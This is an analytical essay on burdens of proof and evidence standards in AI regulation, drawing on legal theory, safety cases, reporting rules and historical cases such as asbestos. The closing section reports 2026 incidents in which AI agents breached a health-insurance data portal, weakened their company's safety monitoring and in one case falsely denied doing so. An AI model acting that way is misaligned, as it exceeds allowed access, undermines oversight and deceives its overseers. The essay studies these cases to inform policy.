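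A law can require developers to supply information about their training runs without requiring them to show that the runs are safe. The American reporting proposal would have done this for their largest runs.

Everyday conversation has unwritten burdens of proof too. Walton retells an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which a man finds a purse on a crowded pavement and a stranger claims it. The man keeps the purse until the stranger describes exactly what is inside. If the man still has doubts, he does nothing, and the stranger doesn't get the purse. Wigmore called this kind of burden the risk of nonpersuasion, according to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010).

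A presumption is what people take for granted until a question is settled. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, describe it as a status attached to a claim, which shifts the burden of proof in a dialogue. Presumptions can make it reasonable to argue from ignorance, which logicians traditionally treat as a fallacy. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, gives the example of someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded and handles it as if it were. This presumption is easy to accept because pointing a gun at the floor takes almost no effort. If the presumption required the owner to destroy the gun, he could fairly ask for evidence first.

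Participants in a policy debate, unlike those in a trial, are looking for a good course of action and may begin without fixed proposals. Walton argues that burdens of proof apply only once people start defending particular proposals. At that point, someone who wants a halt to AI development has to support the claim that it would reduce the danger, and someone who wants to release a model has to support the claim that releasing it will do more good than harm.

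### Grounds for placing a burden

The most familiar rule is that whoever makes a claim must support it. This works well in the purse example, but not when both sides make claims, as when a developer says its model is safe and a critic says it is dangerous. The burden can then depend on how someone words the question. In one of Walton's examples, a member of parliament asks why the government has targeted his constituents with "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks. The minister replies that the government is retraining people, and so accepts a description of the cutbacks that the questioner should have had to defend.

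Another rule places the burden on whoever wants to depart from the status quo. Before a model's release, the developer bears the burden, but once a hundred million people use the model, it shifts to whoever wants to withdraw it. For AI as a whole, people disagree about what the status quo is. An engineer may think of it as steady technical progress, and her neighbour as a world without machines cleverer than people.

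A third reason to put the burden of proof on one side is that it holds the information. Walton describes a customer who sued a dry cleaner over a lost dress but had also lost her receipt. The cleaner's books showed no such dress, and the judge ruled for the cleaner because the customer needed a receipt to prove her case. By similar reasoning, a developer should supply its own test results, since nobody else has them.

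People also argue that whoever gains from an activity should pay for research into its dangers, especially if others bear the risk. That seems fair, but a company that profits from a product has a reason to present the research selectively.

The last ground is that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. This mainly affects the burden of persuasion, because it determines how strong the evidence should be, whereas the argument from information mainly affects the burden of production.

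### How errors set the standard

Suppose a court considers convicting an innocent person ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one. If p is the probability of guilt, the expected cost of a mistaken conviction is 10 × (1 − p) and that of a mistaken acquittal is p. The court should therefore convict only if

p > 10 × (1 − p), which is the same as p > 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

A hospital deciding whether to admit someone with chest pain faces the reverse ratio. If sending home a patient with a heart attack is ten times worse than admitting a healthy one, the hospital should admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas for the comparison between courts and emergency rooms. He concludes that unequal burdens of proof are justified when one kind of error is worse than the other, and that anyone who wants to set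 aside the existential risk from AI needs an exceedingly strong case.

If a false alarm does harm F and a missed warning does harm M, a precaution is justified when the probability of the danger is above F / (F + M). F depends on the precaution, so the threshold does too. Suppose a missed warning does 1,000 units of harm. A test that does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false is justified above a probability of about 0.1 per cent, while a halt that does 500 units is justified only above about 33 per cent.

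Courts rarely set their standards in this way. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow finds the usual justifications weak. High stakes don't in themselves justify the stricter proof that lawyers say criminal cases need, because they make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions. If both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. We expect a surgeon to weigh how an operation would help a sick patient against how it would harm a healthy one, and Kaplow points out that nobody would tell her to operate whenever the chance of disease is above 50 per cent.

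Kaplow's analysis of licences is the part most relevant to AI, because a licence permits or forbids something that has not happened yet. In a simplified version, an activity brings a benefit b in any case and does harm h if it is dangerous, which has probability p. Forbidding it is better if p × h is greater than b, so the threshold for p is b/h. If letting someone drive is worth 1 and a dangerous driver does harm of 5, the examiner should refuse a licence when the chance that the applicant is dangerous is above 20 per cent. If the applicant wants to drive a tanker of chemicals and could do harm of 100 for the same benefit, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Kaplow uses a similar example to show that "more likely than not" is the wrong standard for most licences.

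When a standard is a number, the burden of proof decides the outcome only if credible estimates fall on both sides of that number, as in the earlier example with estimates from 2 to 20 per cent, or if nobody has done any tests.

Rules of proof also influence what people do long before a decision. Kaplow calls the loss of harmful activity *deterrence* and the loss of harmless activity *chilling*. A stricter standard for punishment can increase the number of innocent people punished. Suppose a court convicts 50 of 1,000 innocent suspects, or 5 per cent. A stricter standard reduces the share to 3 per cent, but weaker deterrence leads to more crime and more investigations. If the number of innocent suspects rises to 2,000, the court convicts 60 of them. Approval rules similarly discourage careless projects before anyone applies, but they also discourage some good ones, because a company may spend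 years on a product that it never gets permission to sell.

### Reversing the burden

John Harris and Søren Holm objected that making developers prove safety would halt progress, since nobody can be certain that anything is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common misconception, because developers only have to prove safety up to a set threshold. How much they have to prove depends on where a regulator puts that threshold.

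The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that it gives companies more reason to test their products. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the principle partly because it makes clear to companies that they must research the risks of their products. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argued in 2007 that if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may deliberately avoid finding out. Suppose a launch is worth 10 to a company, a test costs 1, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the test will reveal a danger that prevents the launch. Running the test is then worth 6 on average. Skipping it is worth 10 if the company may launch without a test, but nothing if the product must pass first. The example leaves out lawsuits and the company's own wish to avoid an accident, which are reasons to test under either rule.

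Arcuri (2007), in *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions*, also argues that precaution does not stop technology, because it leads people to understand new products better. This is more plausible when companies can produce the required evidence. A company that has no hope of meeting the standard will take its research elsewhere or give up.

Reversing the burden of proof does not guarantee honest evidence either. If a dangerous model has a 40 per cent chance of passing a test, a developer who runs five independent versions and submits the best result has a 92 per cent chance of a pass. Vecchione (2011) warns that regulation designed to avoid one type of error can make others more likely and so expose the public to danger. A pass mark that developers can reach by repeating the test would be an example. A regulator can ask for every result, or have an outsider run the test.

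Arcuri suggests the two sides could share the burden of proof. Those who want to regulate an activity would have to offer at least some evidence that it might do serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would have to provide certain information to get it approved. For a frontier model, a critic might have to describe a plausible route to disaster, and the developer would have to report whether the model has the abilities this route requires. But if developers keep everything secret until a critic makes a case, the critic may never learn enough to make one.

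### What international courts have said

International courts have been reluctant to reverse the burden of proof. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court dismissed the request. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, arguing that when damage may be irreversible, the burden should fall on the party causing the threat, because that party may hold most of the information. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a shared river, the court said that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

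People sometimes cite the World Trade Organization's 1998 ruling on beef hormones for the same point, but the ruling dealt with precaution and the burden of proof separately. The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. The WTO's Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle did not by itself free judges from the normal rules for interpreting a treaty. It also kept the normal burden of proof, under which the complaining country must first make a basic case and the other must then answer it. But it accepted that a government may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists.

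Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply these cases to AI. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. Following Weeramantry, they consider it logical to place the burden of proof on developers, who should understand the threat from their products before selling them. In their view, states should not authorise an AI product until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They acknowledge that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. They also describe a weaker interpretation, in which the principle only helps governments defend restrictions against challenges under trade or investment law.

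The weaker interpretation is easier to defend. Weeramantry's argument covers who should supply the information but not how much is enough. Few medicines would meet a standard of full understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works. Developers hold the weights and test results but do not fully understand their models. A duty to explain everything would therefore amount to a ban, while developers could easily comply with a duty to hand over what they know.

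### Medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Several industries already have to prove that their products are safe, but none of them carries the whole burden.

| System | What the company must show first | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| American medicines | The medicine is safe and effective for a stated use, usually through controlled trials | Grounds for withdrawing an approved medicine |
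| Aircraft | The design meets detailed rules, and catastrophic failures are extremely improbable | An unsafe condition, before it orders changes to aircraft in service |
| EU chemicals | Data on the hazards of a substance, if the company makes or imports at least a tonne a year | An unacceptable risk, before it restricts the substance |

In medicine, how safe a drug must be depends on its benefit. Regulators may approve a cancer drug despite side effects that would rule out a headache pill, much as Kaplow's formula recommends. The burden of proof can also vary within one system. Walton describes a dispute that arose after patients died from contaminated heparin, a blood thinner with an imported ingredient. A congressional committee member complained that officials had to show at the border that an ingredient was unsafe, and he wanted importers to have to show that it was safe instead.

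Aircraft makers have to meet a far stricter standard. They must show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which regulators generally interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't show this, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. These calculations are reliable only if their assumptions are right. Boeing underestimated the danger from a flight-control system on its 737 MAX, American regulators relied heavily on the company's assessments, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

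The European chemicals regulation, REACH, is the closest to Arcuri's shared burden. Its slogan is "no data, no market", and the amount of data required rises with the tonnage. For most substances, a company must supply information but doesn't need approval. For certain very hazardous ones, it needs an authorisation, and must show either that it can control the risks adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

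The approach used for chemicals is probably the easiest to copy for AI. A medicine has a stated use, but people use a general-purpose model for many things, including homework and hacking, so a trial of one use says little about the others. Aircraft rules rest on decades of accident investigations, and a similar record would be hard to build up for a model that its developer may change several times a year. Requiring developers to supply more data for more capable models, and to get approval only for the most dangerous abilities, would avoid some of these difficulties.

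### Safety cases for AI

A developer required to prove that a system is safe could present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed a similar duty for high-risk AI under the name "affirmative safety". Developers would have to make a positive case that their work keeps risks below acceptable thresholds, and the fact that nobody had found a problem would not be enough.

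In the same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main arguments a developer can make that a model is safe. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that controls such as monitoring would prevent one, that the model can be trusted, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot do serious harm, but this argument stops working as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give substantial help to someone making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model would do so. In effect, the company accepted the burden of proving the model safe, failed to meet it, and took the precaution.

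Arguments from control are harder to make. In January 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one for a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. A team of testers would make the agent try to smuggle out confidential data, and the developer would use the results to judge whether its safeguards would stop an agent that tried this without being made to. Later that year Anthropic published a report, reviewed by the evaluation organisation METR, that called the risk of sabotage by its own models very low but not completely negligible. It published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These reports are more informative than a list of test scores, because a critic can see which assumption to attack. But Anthropic chose the standard of proof and decided whether it had met it.

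Developers cannot prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, as critics often object, but they can show that a failure is rare. If a model makes no serious mistake in n independent trials, its developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. So 3,000 clean trials support a limit of about one in 1,000, provided that the trials resemble real use. This is difficult to ensure, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

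To show that they meet limits as strict as those in aviation, developers would have to calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, as aircraft engineers do. This works less well for AI. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss one attack in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same attack about once in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss exactly the same attacks, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. A regulator who demands a one-in-a-billion limit for a frontier model today is therefore asking for evidence that nobody knows how to produce, although developers can produce it for a limit of one in 1,000 on a well-defined task.

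A safety case can also degenerate into paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers may be tempted to make the same assumption about their systems, so a regulator would do well to pay someone to argue against their safety cases.

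### A presumption in favour of innovation

The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the opposite default, which he called the *proactionary principle*. He considers the freedom to innovate vital to humanity, so anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify the restriction. They must rely on science rather than popular fears, count the opportunities that people would lose, and keep the restriction in proportion to the size and probability of the harm. More also argues that nobody foresaw the value of the most important inventions when they were new. In the early 1960s, for example, people joked that the laser was a solution looking for a problem. An inventor who had to show in advance that the benefits would exceed the risks would often fail because they could not yet imagine the benefits.

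John McGinnis, a legal scholar whom Druzin and colleagues quote, makes a similar argument about AI. He thinks AI is certain to bring substantial benefits and points out that there is no consensus on existential risk, so he would postpone any regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more.

Much of More's principle is compatible with precaution. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration also calls for cost-effective measures, and Kaplow's formula includes lost benefits. The disagreement is over cases that remain unresolved after people have weighed the possible harms and benefits. In those cases, a presumption in favour of innovation makes sense if people can correct their mistakes, as a company can by withdrawing a faulty chatbot. But a company cannot recall a genetically modified organism that has spread in the wild, or the published weights of a model, and the people harmed may have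 had no part in the decision. McGinnis's contrast between certain benefits and disputed risks is also weaker than it seems, because although few people doubt that AI in general will bring benefits, a particular safety test puts only a small part of them at risk.

### Priors instead of burdens

Some people would rather stop talking about burdens of proof. In a 2017 blog post, Häggström invented the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who misuses Karl Popper's philosophy to place the whole burden on the hypothesis they dislike. Popper stressed that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, doubted that people could build superintelligence within a century or so. They dismissed the arguments that it might be possible as showing "mere logical possibility". By Häggström's account, they would have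 accepted only an actual superintelligent machine as proof that it could be built.

Häggström replied that someone with the opposite preference could just as easily assume that people will build superintelligence by 2100 unless someone proves that an obstacle makes it impossible. He thinks neither hypothesis should be the default. When Dubhashi compared the danger with the chance that a particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world, Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the chance was small, but nobody had done the same for AI.

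His criticism is convincing as a point about belief. It also extends to policy, because someone who says that the burden is on the supporters of a pause usually has an unstated prior, an estimate made before seeing the particular evidence. That prior may be that most restrictions do more harm than good, or that new technologies usually turn out well. If people state their priors, others can question them, as Alexander did when he compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species and not only with earlier inventions. Kaplow likewise insists that a licensing authority needs to know how common harmful applicants are, and warns against omitting such figures because they seem improper in a courtroom. With a probability, a benefit and a harm, a regulator can apply Kaplow's formula without asking who has the burden.

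Someone who decides alone and has all the information doesn't need a rule about who must prove what. A regulator is rarely in that position, because she depends on companies for most of her evidence. Her prior estimate of the risk gives them no reason to provide it. Even if she is confident that a typical model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, she needs a rule for developers who don't report their test results.

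## Does waiting for evidence of harm bring the evidence?

A regulator who waits for proof of harm from frontier AI has to rely on the companies, which hold most of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

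More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy. They found strong evidence for some dangers, such as harm from AI-generated media. The evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### High standards for heavy commitments

In September 2024, days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They asked for research on *marginal risk*, the danger that an AI model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

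Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning how its risks differ from those of other computer systems. He has an interest in the outcome, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias, and that he should be a voice in the debate but should not drive it.

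Marginal risk is the right thing to measure when judging a model. If 10 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and 12 per cent could with a model, the model adds 2 percentage points of risk, not 12. But the result depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 10 per cent more likely than its predecessor did. Each release appears to add little risk compared with the one before, but after ten releases an attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was before the first.

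Nobody can measure marginal risk well without testing the models and seeing how people use them. A government that won't require developers to share information about either until it knows the marginal risk may never find out what that risk is. Bommasani and his co-authors largely avoid this problem because they reserve the high standard of evidence for heavy commitments. In the same article, they favour more transparency, suggest a registry of capable models and call for a system to report misuse. They also propose a blueprint setting out in advance which policy should follow which discovery, so that people could agree on a response even if they disagree about how likely they are to need it.

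### What the evidence leaves out

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a policy based only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some dangers. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them, so other developers could not learn from the episode.

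Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse qualities in subtler ways. Anyone who tests only for insults will think the problem is gone.

A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before the one that killed its crew. If we treat the flights as independent trials with the same risk, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

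Casper and colleagues worry most about money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. They also cite research in which most of the computer science academics studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. They add that five of the 17 researchers who called for a high standard of proof had company ties that the researchers' article did not list. A note added later said that several of them had unlisted affiliations. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

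Bias can also exaggerate danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect it does in estimates of extinction risk. Bias in either direction is a reason to want more evidence from people with no stake in the answer.

Waiting may even make some evidence harder to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

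American agencies regularly ask the public for evidence when they consider new rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses.

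The researchers found no reliable difference in self-citation between businesses and other commenters, though they had expected businesses to cite their own work more. Over half of the commenters whose citations they checked cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. About 42 per cent of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 64 per cent when businesses cited their own research.

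Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone show little sign of companies overwhelming regulators with technical information. They also argue that the industry's calls for evidence-based policy conflict with how little evidence companies cite. That criticism is partly fair, but counting citations doesn't capture unpublished facts that a company describes from its own experience, or measure the quality of the sources. The study is better evidence that inviting comments will not, by itself, get companies to document their claims.

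### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues think the answer depends on the kind of rule. *Substantive rules* limit what developers may build or release, and *process rules* govern how they work and what they report. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

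Without a duty to report near misses, a regulator may learn little by waiting for accidents. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a company's AI agents cause 12 near misses a year or only 3, and that one near miss in 50 becomes an accident the public notices. She will probably see no accidents in the first year whichever figure is right. A year without accidents should lower the probability she gives the higher figure only from 50 per cent to about 46.

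If the company must report its near misses, she learns much more. Assuming the near misses happen independently, n reports in a year make the odds that the agents are the riskier kind

4ⁿ × e⁻⁹ to 1.

Twelve reports would raise her estimate above 99.9 per cent, and three would lower it below 1 per cent. But a company that has 12 near misses and reports only 3 of them will look safe, so she also needs a way to catch false reports.

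Without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write their dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company in court. They therefore want the law to require records and let outsiders examine them. Their 15 proposals fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | National institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems |
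| Make developers keep records | Registration of frontier models; basic facts and intended behaviour; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Give the records consequences | Access for officials, and for the public in redacted form; comparison of developers' records in court |
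| Bring problems to light | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reporting |

They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that most had adopted little of this:

| Jurisdiction | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
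| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The table overstates what some jurisdictions had in place because it includes proposals that were not yet in force. These proposals account for everything listed for Brazil, both of the American partial entries and one of the Chinese ones. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers.

Several entries are now out of date. The partial entries for the United States came from the proposed reporting rule, which lapsed. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. California, which the comparison did not cover separately, passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Companies have also done more voluntarily.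 Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, and say that most risk management is still voluntary.

### Is the downside negligible?

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, since the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. For registration alone, the arithmetic supports them. The American proposal would have taken about 5,000 hours a year, or $500,000 at $100 an hour. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster were 0.1 per cent, the rule would pay for itself by removing one two-hundredth of that risk.

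But they compare the paperwork with all the dangers of AI, when they should compare it with only the danger that registration would remove. If no official reads the register, registration removes none. Some of the other 14 proposals also have far greater drawbacks than filling in a form. An independent assessment can delay a release, and a foreign intelligence service would value a file on where a company keeps its computers and how it guards its models. Casper and colleagues reduce the risk from such a file by asking only for high-level information about security and by redacting the public version.

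Comparing records in court can expose a developer to damages, so it is more than a process rule. It might encourage companies to adopt their rivals' best practices, as Casper and colleagues hope, or to copy documents that their rivals' lawyers have approved.

Reporting duties can also create a bias. A regulator who receives reports of every incident but hears nothing about the patients or teachers a model has helped will have one-sided evidence. Reports on how people use a model after release could correct this if they cover benefits as well as harms.

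Casper and colleagues expect the objection that reporting will lead to heavier regulation. They answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded officials, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a good reply to anyone who fears what the reports might show, but it does not answer Hanson, who expects agencies to expand regardless of what they learn.

### How far the two camps agree

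The dispute over process rules has narrowed. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of researchers published a follow-up to the 2024 article. Bommasani told Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, that the follow-up's main idea was that policy should help produce evidence faster. The group wanted governments to make major companies disclose more about their safety practices and to protect outsiders who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues had already asked for much the same.

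The two sides have also moved closer on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned at the time of the veto, accepts observed harm, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from around the world asked governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

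Casado's firm, a16z, still asks for more. Its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* says officials should enforce existing law first, and any new law should clearly define the marginal risks. As a test for substantive rules, this is close to what Bommasani's group said in 2024. If the test also covers reporting duties, the government would need the results of the research before it could require the data for it.

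The two camps have not agreed on how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. A reporting duty would give both sides more facts, but they could still disagree about how large a danger has to be to justify one.

### Missed warnings

People who distrust calls for more evidence often cite tobacco. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from the debate about AI. That one is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about the California bill. The other two are from a doctor who testified about smoking in 1965 and a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990. The three are hard to tell apart. But the resemblance proves little, because an honest sceptic facing a false alarm would also ask for more evidence.

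Bommasani and colleagues, in the California report, describe how tobacco companies weakened efforts to protect the public by suppressing independent research on smoking. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The California report does not accuse AI companies of similar motives, and notes that many have supported transparency. It recommends using the companies' expertise while having outsiders check their claims.

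Asbestos is a more troubling case, because governments had early evidence of harm and still waited. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) gives the dates. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, wrote that asbestos dust was sharp and glass-like under the microscope and had injured workers who breathed it. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and officials largely ignored him. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's warning.

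Deane's observations were evidence, though not yet proof of how asbestos caused disease. A process rule could have required factories to record deaths among their workers long before anyone was ready to ban the material. The European Environment Agency also suggests that governments delay because the people who pay for prevention know who they are and pay soon, while the harm from inaction usually comes later and is spread among many people.

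The agency's book covers 14 hazards, including radiation and CFCs, and its contributors report when the first warnings came and what people did about them. This method can show that disasters often follow neglected warnings, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. Suppose experts issued 1,000 warnings and only 14 were correct. A historian who studied only those 14 would find a correct warning in every case, even though 98.6 per cent of all the warnings were false.

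### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The book's editors had looked for cases of the opposite error, in which a precaution proved unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to suggest examples, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched the literature more thoroughly for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the agency's second volume, describes the results.

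The researchers collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, mostly from a few books and articles, and interviewed experts. They counted a case as a real false alarm if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists had since become highly confident that the suspected danger did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

About a third of the 88 cases were real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third, which included mobile phones, the science was unsettled. Some were scares that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. In others, the critics had considered only part of the danger or had objected to a side effect of the remedy.

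The four false alarms were all American:

- In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to do great damage again, which it did not.
- In 1976 it began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 it required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but, by general scientific agreement, not in people.
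- For years it was reluctant to approve food irradiation, which kills germs and is safe for consumers.

The swine flu case shows how a reasonable fear can lead to a poor remedy. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The programme cost more than $100 million, and the lawsuits probably cost about as much again. A stockpile would also have wasted money, but it would have avoided the injuries.

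Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is "misplaced". Their count does not support so strong a conclusion. They found four false alarms in 88 cases, which is less than 5 per cent, but the 88 include many cases that nobody can classify yet and some that never led to regulation. Counting only the four false alarms and the roughly 30 dangers found to be real, the share of false alarms is about 12 per cent. The cases came from critics' lists, not a random sample of regulations, so neither figure is the failure rate of precautions in general.

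The definition also puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a case a false alarm, because a case whose science is unsettled does not count as one, however weak the evidence of danger. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, adds that the researchers called some dangers real without proof, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts or a statistical association as a cause. The definition leaves out precautions that do more damage than a real danger would have done. Japan's nuclear shutdown would not count as a false alarm, because reactors can melt down.

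A needless ban can also prevent researchers from collecting the data that would show the product was safe, because people stop using it. A neglected danger, by contrast, eventually produces evidence in the form of patients and lawsuits. The two collections establish that governments have often ignored good warnings for decades, but not whether the next warning is more likely to be true or false.

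### The incidents of 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control in any lasting way, and that the evidence for that danger came mainly from tests and theory. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same year.

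In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

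These cases show that agents can break into real systems without anyone asking them to, and can interfere with the tools people use to monitor them. Anyone who wanted evidence of this kind of harm before supporting binding rules now has it.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave. If the 19 cases came from 10 million tasks, the rate would be about one in 500,000. If OpenAI noticed only a tenth of all cases, the true rate would be about one in 50,000. Comparing companies is just as difficult, because a developer that publishes its failures will look worse than one that hides them.

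These incidents are also weak evidence about extinction. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that agents will eventually cause a catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance that people can contain them. If incidents like these were 90 per cent likely by now in the first case and 60 per cent likely in the second, her estimate of catastrophe should rise to about 14 per cent. The increase is modest because some break-ins were likely in either case. An agent that kept copies of itself running for months despite a determined effort to stop it would be much stronger evidence, since that would be far less likely if people could contain such systems.

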